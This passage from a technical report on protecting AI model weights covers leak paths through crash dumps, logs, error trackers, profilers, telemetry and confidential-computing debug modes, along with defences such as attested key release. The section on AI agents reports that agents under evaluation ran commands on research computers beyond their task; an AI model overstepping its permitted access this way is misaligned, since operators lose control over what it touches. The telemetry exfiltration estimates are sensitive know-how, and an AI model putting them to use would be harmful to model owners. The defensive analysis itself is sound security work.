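The calculation assumes that every dump is complete, that nobody deletes any and that one reader can access them all. It also assumes that the operator keeps the same model and divides its weights in the same way throughout. If every group of GPUs divides the model identically, dumps from different groups are interchangeable, so the 54 crashes can be spread across all the groups in a large service.

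The weakest assumption is that crashes hit single GPUs at random. Serving software often splits each layer across the group, so all the GPUs run the same function at the same time on different slices of the weights. A bug like the one in GLM-4.5V would then probably crash every GPU at once, so a single incident could produce all sixteen dumps. Failures can also spread. Kaichao You notes that when the program on one GPU exits, other GPUs that were using its memory may also report faults.

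How much a dump contains also depends on how the operator assigns GPUs to processes. If one process controls all eight GPUs in a server, a default dump can include memory from all eight, because the driver saves every context it can reach. CUDA 13.3 added an option to save only the contexts that had a fault, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*. Without that option, two crashes could be enough to collect the model.

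### How often large GPU clusters fail

Published failure rates show how long 54 crashes might take. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on a family of its models, covers 54 days of training on up to 16,384 GPUs. The job stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about 7.8 times a day. That many GPUs would form 1,024 groups of 16. At the same rate, a single group would fail about once every 132 days and take almost 20 years to reach 54 failures. All 1,024 groups together would reach 54 failures in about a week.

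Other clusters fail at similar rates. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) reports 6.50 failures per thousand server-days on one Meta research cluster and 2.34 on another, with eight GPUs in each server. At those rates, a cluster of 16,384 GPUs would have about 13 or 5 failures a day, respectively above and below the Llama 3 figure.

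But most of these failures wouldn't leave a GPU dump. Kaichao You explains that hardware errors, such as a broken connection between GPUs, don't trigger one because no particular thread caused them. Meta attributed 54 of its 419 interruptions to software bugs, which is one a day. If each bug produced one full dump, the 1,024 groups would need about 54 days instead of a week, and a single group would need about 150 years.

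These figures all come from training or research clusters, so they are only a rough guide to serving. A stable service may crash less often, but serving software also takes requests from strangers, and if one kind of request triggers a bug, the crash recurs every time somebody sends it. The rates suggest that random crashes are a small risk for an operator with one small group of GPUs, while an operator with thousands of GPUs can't rely on crashes being rare. For both, a single fault that hits a whole group at once would matter more than the average crash rate.

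### Removing secrets from crash reports

Researchers have worked on redacting crash reports for over twenty years, mainly to protect users of desktop software. With *Scrash* (Broadwell, Harren and Sastry, 2003), programmers label sensitive variables in the source code. The tool then finds which other variables could receive the same data and moves them all to a separate region of memory, which the crash report omits. This approach suits weights well, because an inference server keeps track of exactly which large blocks of memory it has allocated for them.

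Ding, Hu and colleagues (2020) took the opposite approach in *Desensitization*. Their tool keeps data that bear on the bug or a possible attack, such as pointers (stored memory addresses), and replaces the rest with zeros. In tests on crashes from browsers and other programs, it removed 80.9% of the non-zero bytes from core dumps and 49.0% from minidumps, a smaller type of crash report. The resulting reports were about half the original size.

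If a removal rate of 80.9% held for the example above, about 12 GB of the 62.5 GB share would remain. The actual remainder would probably be much smaller, because weights rarely look like pointers. On common processors, the top two bytes of an ordinary program's 64-bit pointer are zero, so four neighbouring BF16 weights could look like a pointer only if the weight in those two bytes were exactly zero. But this is a guess about a tool that nobody has tested on an AI server. The percentage of bytes removed is also a poor measure for weights, because even a small remainder adds to what other dumps contain.

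Redacting a dump after it is complete also leaves a full copy of the weights in place until the redaction finishes, and the copy may remain if the redaction program fails halfway. Leaving the weights out from the start avoids this. Redaction is more useful for the rest of the dump, where secrets such as user prompts and passwords can be anywhere.

### Flaws in the crash handlers

The handler itself can have bugs. In May 2025, the security company Qualys disclosed flaws in two common Linux crash handlers: Apport, which Ubuntu uses, and systemd-coredump, which Fedora and recent versions of Red Hat Enterprise Linux use. Both were race conditions, errors that depend on the timing of events. Just after a crash, the handler could confuse the failed process with a different one, treat a privileged program's dump as an ordinary user's file, and let that user read it. Qualys demonstrated the problem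 by recovering password hashes, the scrambled form in which Linux stores passwords.

Both flaws had moderate severity ratings, and an attacker needed an account on the machine to exploit them. They affected programs that run with more privileges than the user who starts them. An inference server normally doesn't run this way, so the flaws probably would not have exposed weights directly. However, an attacker who worked out an administrator's password from its hash could read every dump on the machine. Until patches were available, administrators could protect their machines by turning off dumps for privileged programs.

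For weights, the handler's position matters more than these particular bugs, because it runs as root outside the container and receives the memory of any process that crashes. Running the inference software in a tightly restricted container does not restrict the handler, so a list of the programs that can read the weights should include it.

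## Logs, error traces, profilers and monitoring

Logs, error traces, profiles and metrics, unlike crash dumps, contain only the data that code selects. How much of a model they can include depends on the tool and its settings, and the defaults vary considerably.

### Printed tensors

The simplest way for weights to get into a log is for a program to print them. By default, PyTorch prints a tensor in full only if it has no more than 1,000 numbers, according to PyTorch's *torch.set_printoptions*. For a larger tensor, it shows only the first and last three entries of each dimension. An 8,192 × 8,192 weight matrix therefore appears as a 6 × 6 grid, which is 36 of its 67 million numbers. Printing the matrix again gives the same 36 numbers, so repeated printouts can't be combined into a full model the way crash dumps can.

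An engineer can remove the limit with one line of code by choosing PyTorch's "full" print profile. PyTorch's *Source code for torch._tensor_str* keeps the print settings in one object shared by the whole program. Changing them to see one tensor in full therefore also lengthens every other printed tensor, including those in log statements that other people wrote. The limit applies only to PyTorch's own printed form, so if code converts a tensor to an ordinary Python list, printing the list shows every number.

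Printed weights can be precise enough to recover the originals exactly. PyTorch prints four digits after the decimal point, which in scientific notation (1.2345e-02) gives five significant digits, enough for a BF16 weight. In plain decimal notation, small weights lose digits, so 0.0012345 becomes 0.0012. Each printed number takes about 14 characters with its sign, comma and spacing, compared with two bytes in memory, so printing the full matrix would add nearly 1 GB to the log.

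### Error trackers

An error tracker collects error reports from many programs in one place. Its library runs inside each program and, when something fails, sends a report with an error trace, also called a stack trace. *Options for Python*, the settings page for the widely used tracker Sentry, shows that the library also captures local variables by default, which are the named values each function was working with. The default settings cover up to 100 function calls per report and send every error.

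On an inference server, a failing function's local variables may well include a weight tensor, or activations that would help someone reconstruct one.

Several limits affect how much of a tensor gets into the report. Sentry's *How to increase the amount of data shown in stack trace's variables* gives a default of 10 entries per list and five levels of nesting, and two lines of code can raise both. A tensor probably arrives as printed text, abbreviated by PyTorch, because it is not a list. Before version 2.34.0 of its library, Sentry cut text values at 1,024 characters. It then raised the limit to 100,000, and since version 2.61 there has been no default limit.

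Suppose a program with the "full" print profile on fails while handling a vector of 4,096 weights, which prints as about 57,000 characters. The error report would have included about 70 of those weights under the oldest default, and would include all of them under either later default. An operator who kept the library up to date therefore lost the protection without changing a setting. Sentry still drops any report above a maximum total size, and a fully printed large matrix would almost certainly exceed it.

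Operators can turn off the capture of local variables with one setting, and off is the better default for a server with secret weights. PostHog's *Code variables in Python* describes a similar feature that is off until the operator enables it, for the whole program or for chosen blocks of code.

### Experiment trackers

Engineers use experiment trackers to compare training runs. *How do I log gradients and model weights with wandb watch*, from the tracker maker Weights & Biases, describes a function that records histograms from a model as it trains. By default, the function records gradients once every 1,000 training batches, but engineers can set it to record weights instead, or both.

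A histogram counts how many values fall within each range but does not show the values themselves. Like an average, it reveals practically nothing about any single weight in a large matrix. Weights & Biases suggests weight histograms to engineers who care about speed, because they take less computation than gradient histograms. Engineers have no strong reason to avoid them. The tracker can also record the model's computational graph, which reveals its architecture, but this is off by default.

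A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at some point in training. PyTorch's *wandb logger* describes an add-on that can send checkpoints to the Weights & Biases cloud. The same tool can therefore send the same company either a harmless histogram or the complete model. A firewall rule that allows traffic to the tracker allows both, so the operator has to control what the tool sends as well as where it connects.

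### Profilers, memory snapshots and hardware counters

Profilers mostly record timings. PyTorch's *torch.profiler* reference page (2020, last updated May 2026) describes a tool that lists each operation and how long it took on the CPU and GPU. It can also record tensor shapes, memory use, source-code lines and counts of arithmetic operations, but these are off by default. The tool usually writes its results to a trace file in a local directory.

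None of those options records the values inside tensors, but a program can add any metadata it likes to the trace. Recording shapes also makes the profiler hold on to tensors for longer, which can lead to extra copies in memory. These copies don't enter the trace, but a crash dump made while they exist could include them.

A PyTorch memory snapshot lists which blocks of GPU memory are in use, but not their contents, so it doesn't include model weights. If the engineer has turned on history recording, it also shows when the program requested each block and from which line of code. PyTorch's viewer runs on the engineer's own computer and uploads nothing. NVIDIA's *Checkpointing CUDA Applications with CRIU* describes a tool that copies the contents of GPU memory to the host, so that a second program, CRIU, can save the whole running process and restore it later. If that process is an inference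 server, the saved copy would include its weights. Because both tools' outputs could be called "memory snapshots", a policy that permits them should name the tool it means.

Engineers can use the profiler in NVIDIA's *Nsight Compute* to get detailed performance metrics for individual GPU functions. According to NVIDIA's release notes, the profiler takes memory checkpoints when it replays a stretch of GPU work. An operator should find out where those temporary copies go before using the profiler on a machine with secret weights.

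Ordinary hardware metrics, such as temperature, power draw and memory in use, amount to a few numbers per GPU. Performance counters are more detailed, and NVIDIA's *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM* explains that the company restricted them to administrators after a 2018 paper showed that they made side-channel attacks practical. Since driver version R610, administrators can grant narrower permissions, for example to profile only the work within a program's own GPU context. However, an older setting that opens the counters to all users overrides the new permissions, so a machine may look restricted while every user can still read its counters.

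| Tool | Records by default | Can also record | Usual destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed tensors (PyTorch) | All numbers up to 1,000; above that, three at each end of each dimension | Every number | The program's log |
| Error tracker (Sentry) | Stack trace and local variables | Longer lists and deeper nesting | Sentry, or the operator's own installation |
| Error tracker (PostHog) | Errors without local variables | Local variables | PostHog |
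| Experiment tracker (Weights & Biases) | Histograms of gradients | Histograms of weights, model graph, complete checkpoints | The company's cloud |
| Profiler (PyTorch) | Operations and their timings | Shapes, memory use, source lines, free metadata | Local trace file |
| Memory snapshot (PyTorch) | Blocks of GPU memory in use | History of requests, with source lines | Local file |
| GPU profiler (NVIDIA) | Performance metrics for GPU functions | Further metrics; temporary memory copies during replay | Report file |
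| Performance counters (NVIDIA) | Nothing for ordinary users | Counts of events inside the GPU | Whichever profiler reads them |

These defaults would expose at most a few dozen numbers from a large weight matrix. Serious exposures happen when engineers change settings for good reasons, such as printing a matrix in full to find a faulty value or uploading checkpoints to protect a long training run.

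### Why monitoring pipelines are hard to guard

A small program on the server usually picks up each log line and forwards it to a collector, which sends copies to a searchable database, an alerting system and a long-term archive. Some of these systems may keep the line for months or years.

Many programs write to the logging pipeline, and nobody oversees all of them. On an inference server, the serving software, its libraries, the GPU driver and the operating system each have their own log statements. Lyons, Gamba and colleagues (2023), in *Log*, studied a system with the same structure, the log shared by all software on an Android phone. Ordinary apps can read only their own entries, but many preinstalled apps from phone makers, network operators and Google can read the whole log. Some of those apps contain code from advertising and analytics companies, which also gets that access. When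 an app crashes, the user can also choose to send the log to Google, including entries from apps that weren't involved in the crash.

Sanitising log statements one at a time is close to hopeless. In 2010, Dan Rosenberg proposed a patch to restrict who could read the Linux kernel's log. According to Lyons and colleagues, he called it futile to sanitise thousands of separate statements and thought the cleaned log would be less useful. Linux systems now widely use a version of his patch.

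Restricting who can read logs is harder on a company's servers than on one computer. On-call engineers, the security team, capacity planners and often an outside company that runs the monitoring service all need them. The operator cannot simply stop collecting logs, because they are often the only way to diagnose a failure in the field, as *Protecting Privacy in Software Logs* (2024) points out. If weights get into the logs, the operator has to find and delete every copy, including those in the outside company's backups.

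### A terabyte in ten days

Telemetry pipelines normally carry heavy traffic, which makes an unusual transfer hard to see. Suppose a service sends 10 TB of telemetry a day and 1% of it is weight data. At 100 GB a day, 1 TB would leave in ten days, enough for a trillion-parameter model. If the daily volume normally varies by 5%, or 500 GB, nobody watching the total would notice the extra 100 GB.

An operator who watches each server separately has a better chance of noticing the transfer. If 1,000 servers each normally send about 10 GB a day, a server that also sent all 100 GB of weight data in one day would send about 110 GB, eleven times its usual amount. But if the data were spread evenly across all the servers, each would send only about 1% more than usual.

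The example assumes that the log holds compact binary data. If it held printed BF16 numbers, at 14 characters for every two bytes, the same terabyte of weights would become 7 TB of text and take 70 days. The example also assumes that each day's logs contain a new part of the model. A stray log statement tends to print the same tensors repeatedly, so an accident would rarely leak a whole model this way, but an intruder who controls what a server logs could avoid this repetition.

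### How often sensitive data gets into logs

No comparable measurements exist for model weights, but several exist for personal data on phones. Lyons (2023) found personal information in the logs of 94.1% of devices in a field study for a master's thesis, *Be Careful What You Write, Someone Might Read It*. In *Do Privacy Policies Match with the Logs?*, Chen, Ahir and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 Android apps for 15 minutes each and collected 86.8 million log lines. They found leaks of sensitive information in 67.6% of the apps and note that many apps send their logs to remote servers or analytics companies.

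Chen, Deo and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Private Information Logged?*, found leaks in 51 of 78 current apps, though 562 of the 651 leaked items identified only the type of phone. About 15% of the leaked items stood alone as a single word. The rest were part of something larger, such as a structured record that a developer had logged whole, probably without thinking about everything in it. A developer could make the same mistake with a tensor, since logging one short variable name may output millions of numbers.

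Log entries can together reveal a secret that no single entry contains. Lyons and colleagues examined the exposure-notification system that Google and Apple built for COVID-19. Android logged the name of each screen that an app opened, and one consent screen appeared only after the user had entered a valid code for a positive test. Anyone who could read the log could infer the diagnosis. Google changed the system after the researchers reported the problem. Checking each log field on its own would probably have missed this leak, and would probably also miss activations that look harmless until someone collects enough of them.

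All this evidence comes from phones, where apps constantly handle personal data and developers risk little by logging carelessly. A company would presumably take more care with its most valuable model. But its engineers use similar logging tools and work under similar pressure to fix faults quickly, and much of the code on their servers was written outside the company.

### What redaction and secret scanners look for

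Most operators try to catch secrets by searching for them, and redaction tools often search by variable name. Sentry removes values whose names match a built-in list that includes "auth", "token" and "password", while PostHog masks variables with names such as "password" or "secret". On a language-model server, such a list can remove harmless data and miss model weights. Sentry would remove a variable called "token", which may hold only a piece of a word, but keep one called "weight".

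Secret scanners look at the text itself. Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, describes the usual design as a table of patterns together with a test for randomness. Each pattern describes one kind of credential, for example a certain prefix followed by 43 letters and digits. The randomness test measures entropy, which for a string of characters is

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

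where *pᵢ* is the share of the string that consists of character *i*. The string "aaaa" has an entropy of 0 bits per character, and "abcd" has 2. A long random key in base64, a common encoding with 64 characters, comes close to 6 bits, well above ordinary English text.

Scanners can fail even on the credentials they are built to find. Mishra tested a scanner with 43 patterns. It detected at least 99.76% of credentials in ten kinds of surrounding text, but only 52.33% when the credential ended in a hyphen. When an unexpected character followed the credential, Gitleaks, a widely used scanner, missed six of the nine credential types it otherwise detects. Developers can repair such faults, as Mishra did for the 43-pattern scanner.

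Tensors pose a more basic problem because they have no format to match. A weight has no prefix or fixed length, and 0.0123 could also be a response time in seconds. Measuring entropy doesn't help much either. Printed numbers use about 16 different characters, counting digits, signs, decimal points, commas, spaces and the letter "e", so their entropy can't exceed 4 bits per character and is normally lower. A threshold low enough to catch printed weights would also catch tables of measurements. Weights in base64 would score high, but so do compressed files, images and checksums, all of which are common in telemetry.

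*TENET* (2026) provides limited direct evidence, from only two cases, that a good pattern-based detector can miss a secret because it is stored as a list of numbers. The paper's detector looks for secrets that small apps inside the messaging service Telegram leave in storage, and it found 96.7% of them in a test. Among those it missed were two recovery phrases for cryptocurrency wallets, which the apps had stored as comma-separated integers instead of words.

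An operator could instead compare outgoing data with the weights. This would catch exact copies, but rounding the numbers or multiplying them all by two would defeat it. The monitoring system would also need some record of the weights, which would itself have to be protected.

Redaction can also run too late or miss a secret. In *Towards Secure Logging*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 101 security problems with logging code from 63 software projects. The largest group, 43 problems, involved redaction, which was missing in 36 cases and faulty in 7. Apache Hive, a data-warehouse system, logged queries before redacting them. Apache Kafka, a data-streaming system, masked passwords in its settings, but if someone misspelled the setting's name, it logged the password as an unknown value. These are only problems that somebody noticed and reported, so they don't show how often redaction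 fails.

Scanners can also miss secrets because they run too early. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) traces credentials that appear in public web applications although they were never in the source code. An automated build step inserts them after every scanner has finished. Weights are never in the source code either, so a scan of the code can at best find the log statement that would print them.

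Human or automated reviewers can look for such statements. Yuan and colleagues tested eight language models on their collection, and none recognised more than 30% of the redaction problems. Today's models are much more capable and would probably do better.

### Limits on size, fields and types

Weights may look like any other numbers, but they take up a lot of space, so an operator can block them by deciding in advance what each log event may contain. For example, an event for a finished request might contain only a request number, a duration, a token count and an error code from a fixed list, with the logging system rejecting anything else. This doesn't require a scanner that recognises weights, because a 134 MB matrix doesn't fit in a 200-byte event.

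Type checks catch the mistake earlier. A logging function can reject a tensor, or any list with more than a handful of numbers, before it becomes text. This would catch stray print statements and structured records logged in full. Existing tools have hooks for this. Sentry, for example, lets operators supply a function that can change or discard each report before it leaves the program.

A function that runs inside the program it checks protects against accidents, but not against an intruder who has taken over that program. That requires a separate program to do the checking. Apple's cloud service for AI requests logs only fields that engineers have specified in advance.

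Even a strict format leaves some room for deliberate leaks. Suppose each of 1,000 servers sends one event per second with ten numeric fields of 8 bytes. An intruder who filled every field with weight data could send

1,000 × 86,400 × 80 bytes ≈ 6.9 GB a day

and would need about 145 days for 1 TB, compared with ten days in the earlier example. The monitoring charts would also show nonsense the whole time. A more careful intruder would change only the last digits of each number and leave the charts looking normal. Rounding prevents that. If each field can take only 1,000 different values, it carries about 10 bits instead of 64, and the terabyte takes roughly two and a half years.

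These limits work because models are large, so they do little to protect small secrets. The seed and 20,000 two-byte numbers that are enough to repeat the fine-tuning run would fit into ordinary metrics within a day. Passwords and encryption keys, including the key to the stored weights, are short enough to pass almost any size limit, so pattern scanners are still worth running for them. Fixed fields also make some faults harder to diagnose, because the most helpful clue to a new bug is often a message that nobody planned for. In another case from Yuan and colleagues, Hive's error messages included the row of data that had caused the failure, which leaked user data but was also what an engineer would have wanted to see.

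## Debugging access and what confidential computing disables

When the logs don't explain a fault, engineers usually want to examine the server while it runs. Debugging access lets them decide on the spot what to look at, which can include the weights.

The danger of debugging access depends on what its holder can read and change. The ability to make changes can be enough to expose the weights. For example, someone who can't read GPU memory but controls a server's startup settings could turn on GPU crash dumps, which would write the weights to a file.

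### From remote shells to returned parts

A remote shell is a command line on another machine. Its user can read the files and run the programs that the account permits, so on a well-configured server an ordinary account may have access to the logs but not the weights. A notebook is a web page where an engineer types code that a program on the server runs. If that program has loaded a model, one line of code can print or change any weight tensor.

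A debugger can attach to a running program, pause it, and read or overwrite its memory. Linux normally allows only administrators and the account that started the program to do this. CUDA-GDB, the NVIDIA debugger that also opens GPU crash dumps, gives the same access to code running on the GPU, where most of the weights are.

Administrators of the host can read memory without a debugger. They control the kernel, which can read the memory of every process. On a host that runs virtual machines, they also control the hypervisor, which can read each virtual machine's memory. Software alone can't prevent this because one kernel module can disable or bypass another, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out.

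A cloud provider's staff may also have access to the control plane, the administrative interfaces for shutting down, duplicating or reconfiguring customers' machines. Someone who can duplicate a machine may get a copy of its data without logging in. Amazon Web Services (AWS) designed its Nitro System to give its operators no access and put this guarantee in its service terms. Customers can hardly check this guarantee themselves, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that a third party has verified it.

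Most servers also have a management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard that works even when the server has crashed or is switched off. It can typically restart the server, show its console and install firmware, so whoever controls it can influence what software the server runs next. It can also switch an H100 GPU's confidential-computing protections on or off, according to NVIDIA's introduction to confidential computing on that chip.

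Chips and circuit boards have test ports, often of a standard type called JTAG, which manufacturers use to find faults. An engineer with full access to such a port can stop a processor and read its registers and memory without going through the operating system. Manufacturers usually lock these functions on the chips they sell. The owner of the weights has to rely on the manufacturer's account of who can unlock a chip, and should ask whether an unlocked chip can still pass attestation.

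Operators may return failed parts to the vendor. A returned GPU is unlikely to contain any weights, because GPU memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off. Storage drives keep their contents, so a failed drive may hold crash dumps or a decrypted copy of the weights that the operator can no longer erase. Encrypting everything on the drive from the start removes most of this risk. An operator who doesn't trust the encryption can destroy failed drives instead of returning them.

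### AI agents with debugging access

AI agents now have many of these kinds of access too. An agent that repairs servers needs a shell and sometimes a debugger, and it can do whatever its account permits.

An agent also sends what it reads to more places than a human engineer does. The output of each command is added to the agent's prompt, which goes to the servers running its model, and another company may own those servers. If the agent prints a weight tensor while looking for a faulty value, the numbers go to those servers and also end up in the transcript of its work.

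Agents may use their access for things nobody asked them to do. According to OpenAI, agents it was evaluating in July 2026 went beyond their task and ran commands on its own research computers. Operators can limit the damage by giving agents separate accounts with few permissions and requiring a second person to approve risky commands.

### What a TEE changes

A TEE stops the host administrator from inspecting the program or virtual machine inside it, including with a debugger outside the TEE. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that NVIDIA extended this protection from the processor to the GPU with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

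People who can log in to the TEE itself can still see inside it. A remote shell, notebook server or debugger included in its software image works as it would anywhere else. Attestation doesn't prevent this, since an image with a shell passes as long as the owner has approved its hash. The owner has to leave such tools out of the image, as Apple did with remote shells on its AI servers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest leaving out the control programs that cloud providers often install inside customers' virtual machines.

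### NVIDIA's three modes

An H100 can run in three modes, which differ in how much they protect and how much an engineer can measure:

| Mode | Protections | Performance counters | When the GPU accepts work |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-Off | None of the confidential-computing features | Available, subject to the usual permissions | At once |
| CC-On | All active | Disabled | After somebody marks it as ready, normally once attestation has succeeded |
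| CC-DevTools | Disabled, though programs follow the same steps as in CC-On | Enabled | At once |

In CC-On mode, the GPU driver runs inside the CPU's TEE. It encrypts the weights and places them in a shared buffer in ordinary memory, and the GPU fetches and decrypts them. The driver and the GPU also encrypt the commands and error details they exchange, so the host can't read those either. The weights are unencrypted inside the GPU, where a hardware firewall blocks the host's access.

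CC-DevTools exists because encryption slows down programs that move a lot of data, and engineers need counters and traces to find out where the time goes. They rarely need the real weights for this, because an operation's running time depends mainly on the shapes of its tensors. Tensors of the same shapes filled with random numbers would usually work.

The host chooses the GPU's mode, even though confidential computing is meant to protect against the host. A new mode takes effect only after a reset, and the GPU's firmware erases the GPU's memory and state at startup, so a host operator who switches from CC-On to CC-DevTools gets an empty GPU. The weights are at risk if a server then loads them onto that GPU again without checking its mode.

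CC-DevTools, in the last column of the table, has a weakness that NVIDIA (2025) lists as a known issue in its August 2025 release notes. A GPU in CC-On mode accepts no work until somebody sets its "ready" marker, but in CC-DevTools the marker is already set. An engineer who forgets the attestation step will notice at once in CC-On, because nothing runs, whereas in CC-DevTools the model runs normally without protection. NVIDIA advises users to always attest the GPU first, because attestation clearly identifies a GPU in CC-DevTools mode and then fails.

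NVIDIA's rules for using profiling and debugging tools with confidential computing have changed. In February 2024, NVIDIA listed profiling with Nsight Systems and GPU crash dumps as supported, but not debuggers such as CUDA-GDB (NVIDIA, 2024). Its late-2025 operations guide states that firewalls block tools such as Nsight Systems in confidential mode (NVIDIA, 2025), and its newer debugger manual requires debug mode for GPU dumps. It is unclear whether the 2024 list applied to CC-On or only to CC-DevTools. An operator with older drivers should test whether these tools work in CC-On, using a model whose weights aren't secret.

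Large models raise a further problem because they need several GPUs. In NVIDIA's August 2025 release, the ordinary confidential mode allowed only one GPU for each virtual machine, a limit NVIDIA called temporary. A separate mode for eight Hopper GPUs in one virtual machine encrypted traffic between the processor and the GPUs but not among the GPUs. The unencrypted traffic consists mostly of activations, which can reveal weights if someone records enough of them. NVIDIA's profiling tools did not work in this mode.

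### Debug settings on Intel, AMD and AWS

The processor's TEE has a debug setting of its own, separate from the GPU's mode.

| | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP | AWS Nitro Enclaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the TEE protects | A virtual machine | A virtual machine | A small isolated virtual machine |
| Debug setting | The DEBUG attribute | Bit 19 of the guest policy | A launch option |
| What it opens | The host can read and change private memory and processor state | The host can have the firmware decrypt private memory | The machine that started the enclave can read its console |
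| When someone sets it | At creation | At launch | At launch |
| How it appears in attestation | As an attribute | In the policy | All measurements are zero |

Intel (2025) describes a virtual machine with the DEBUG attribute as "by nature, untrusted". The attribute does not affect other protected machines on the same server. If a machine lacks the attribute, the host cannot use the functions that read and write its private memory, but can still read what Intel treats as non-secret, such as entries in the tables that map the machine's memory. Two basic clock-cycle counters also keep running.

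Intel TDX has attributes separate from DEBUG for performance monitoring and telemetry. According to Intel's white paper on TDX, the protected machine can use performance monitoring only if someone authorised it at creation. Another attribute lets the host collect telemetry through a separate channel while the machine runs. It is off by default, and Intel warns that it may leak side-channel information. The attestation report includes all these attributes, so the owner of the weights should check each one against its expected value, not only DEBUG.

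On AMD processors, the owner of the virtual machine supplies a policy at launch, and firmware on a separate security processor enforces it. According to AMD's specification, nobody can change the policy during the machine's lifetime, and the policy stays with the machine if the operator moves it to another server. Murik (2023), a Linux developer, explained that when the host asks for a decrypted page, the firmware checks whether the policy allows debugging and returns an error if it doesn't.

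A patch proposed for KVM, Linux's built-in hypervisor, shows how this setting can affect ordinary diagnostic output. KVM has a debugging function that prints a virtual machine's state. With the patch, if the policy allows debugging, that function first has the firmware decrypt the machine's saved processor state. This state includes registers, which hold little data but can contain an encryption key in use.

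The patch also shows that the debug bit's meaning is reversed between versions of AMD's technology. Setting the bit to 1 allows debugging in SEV-SNP, but setting the corresponding bit to 1 in older versions forbids it. Leaving the bit at 0 blocks debugging in SEV-SNP but allows it in the older versions, so an engineer who moves between them could enable debugging by mistake.

AWS's debug mode exposes much less than Intel's or AMD's. It lets the parent machine read the enclave's console, which is only a stream of text. AWS still withholds usable attestation from any enclave in this mode. This caution is sensible for model weights, since a program can print them to a console as easily as to a log.

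### Refusing keys to machines in debug mode

The most dependable safeguard is a key service that refuses to release the weight key to a machine in debug mode, because the machine can't expose weights it never receives.

An AWS attestation document contains hashes of the enclave's image, kernel and applications. AWS's sample key policy lists the expected hashes and allows decryption only when those in the request match. According to AWS's *Cryptographic attestation*, an enclave that starts in debug mode or with an attached console produces all-zero hashes, so the comparison fails. A request with no attestation document also fails, according to AWS's guide to its key service. If the request succeeds, AWS encrypts the reply with a public key from the attestation document, as in the reference design of Pattern Labs and Anthropic.

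Suppose the approved image has a hash that begins 7fb5c5. An enclave that runs this image normally presents that hash and receives the key. If the enclave runs the same image in debug mode, it presents 96 zeros instead and does not receive the key.

Microsoft's Azure cloud makes the debug setting an explicit condition. Its attestation service converts the hardware's report into named claims. A sample rule in Microsoft's *Claim sets* approves an enclave on Intel SGX, a TEE for single programs, only if debugging is off and the expected company signed the program. AMD's virtual machines have an equivalent debugging claim. According to Microsoft's guide to key release, the key service then compares the claims with the policy attached to the key.

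Microsoft recommends checking the program's signer instead of its exact hash, because the hash changes with every small edit. This weakens the protection for weights. A developer's signing key may also have signed a test version that prints every tensor, and a rule that checks only the signer and the debug setting would accept that version, which can leak weights even with debug mode off. An owner who wants to control what the program logs should either check the exact hash or make sure that the production signing key signs only the production program.

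Test policies create another risk. Anjuna's *Updating the KMS policy to authorize AWS Nitro Enclaves*, a guide from a security company, has engineers test the connection to the key service first with an enclave in debug mode and then with a production enclave. It also warns that debug enclaves should never have access to production secrets. Every enclave in debug mode has the same all-zero measurements, so if somebody leaves the zeros in the policy after the test, it would accept any program that someone with the right cloud role chose to run in debug mode.

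This helps explain why Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if an enclave in debug mode can decrypt the weights, they can probably be decrypted outside the TEE as well. A key service that accepts a debug enclave has either stopped checking which program is requesting the key or never required attestation.

An operator can't obtain the key in normal mode and then switch on debugging to read the weights. AMD's technology fixes the debug policy for the life of the virtual machine, and an NVIDIA GPU erases its memory when its mode changes. A single check of the debug setting therefore stays valid for a long time, but it doesn't cover later changes to the running program, such as those made by an intruder who exploits a bug.

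The key service also has to account for the GPU. A virtual machine with debugging off can be attached to a GPU in CC-DevTools mode, and a report about the processor alone won't reveal this. The owner can require attestation of both before releasing the key, or have the program inside the processor's TEE check the GPU before sending it any weights. The second option requires the owner to trust the program to perform that check.

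### Who can change the key policy

People who can edit the key policy can grant themselves the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an intruder who takes over a cloud administrator's account, finds the encrypted weights in storage, edits the policy and decrypts the weights, all without touching the TEE or its debug setting. The list of people with access to the weights should therefore include everyone who can change that policy.

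They compare three places for the key service:

- The cloud provider's own service is the most convenient, but an intruder in the cloud account, or the provider itself, could get around its rules.
- A service on the model owner's own machine avoids the risk from the cloud account. The owner then has to build it securely, expose it to a network and check attestation documents correctly.
- A service inside the inference TEE keeps the key within the protected area. This is the hardest to build, because some TEEs have no permanent storage in which to keep a key.

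Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 as effectively demanding the third option. For especially risky models, they also suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load weights. That would make an unexpected request stand out, but a service would take longer to recover after a crash.

If the owner replaces an image because it logged too much but leaves the old image's hash in the policy, an intruder can start the old image and it will still receive the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the general form of this attack "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". The owner can prevent it by removing the old hash, which is easy to forget because nothing stops working if the hash stays.

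### Auditing where the weights go

Attestation doesn't show that a program is harmless, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic require that the model owner be able to audit how the weights move through it. The owner should be able to confirm that the program doesn't duplicate the weights, log them or copy them outside the protected area.

An audit begins with the source code but must also cover the compiled program, because the two may differ. An intruder who controls the build machines could add a function that copies the weights out without changing the source. Pattern Labs and Anthropic prefer a reproducible build, in which two parties compile the same source separately and get identical files. If that isn't possible, specialists can compare the compiled program with the source using analysis tools, which is slower and less certain.

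The image also contains code that the owner did not write, such as the operating system, Python and PyTorch. An error tracker that captures local variables would also be in the image. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty image and adding only the libraries the program needs. This leaves fewer places for a stray log statement, although a modern inference server still needs a lot of outside code.

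The hash in an attestation covers only the data that was measured, so if a server downloads its logging settings after it starts, somebody can change those settings without changing the hash of the image. The print limits and error-tracker options described earlier are such settings. The owner can have them attested by building them into the image or by having the program add them to a separate measurement while it runs, which Intel's TDX supports.

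An audit is easier if the program has few ways to send data out. In the reference design, the enclave can communicate only through one predefined channel to the host, and a list on the host determines which outside services it can reach. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this list may be too permissive or out of date. For example, an entry for a monitoring company that the server no longer uses would leave open a route that nobody expects data to take.

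### What NVIDIA's threat model leaves out

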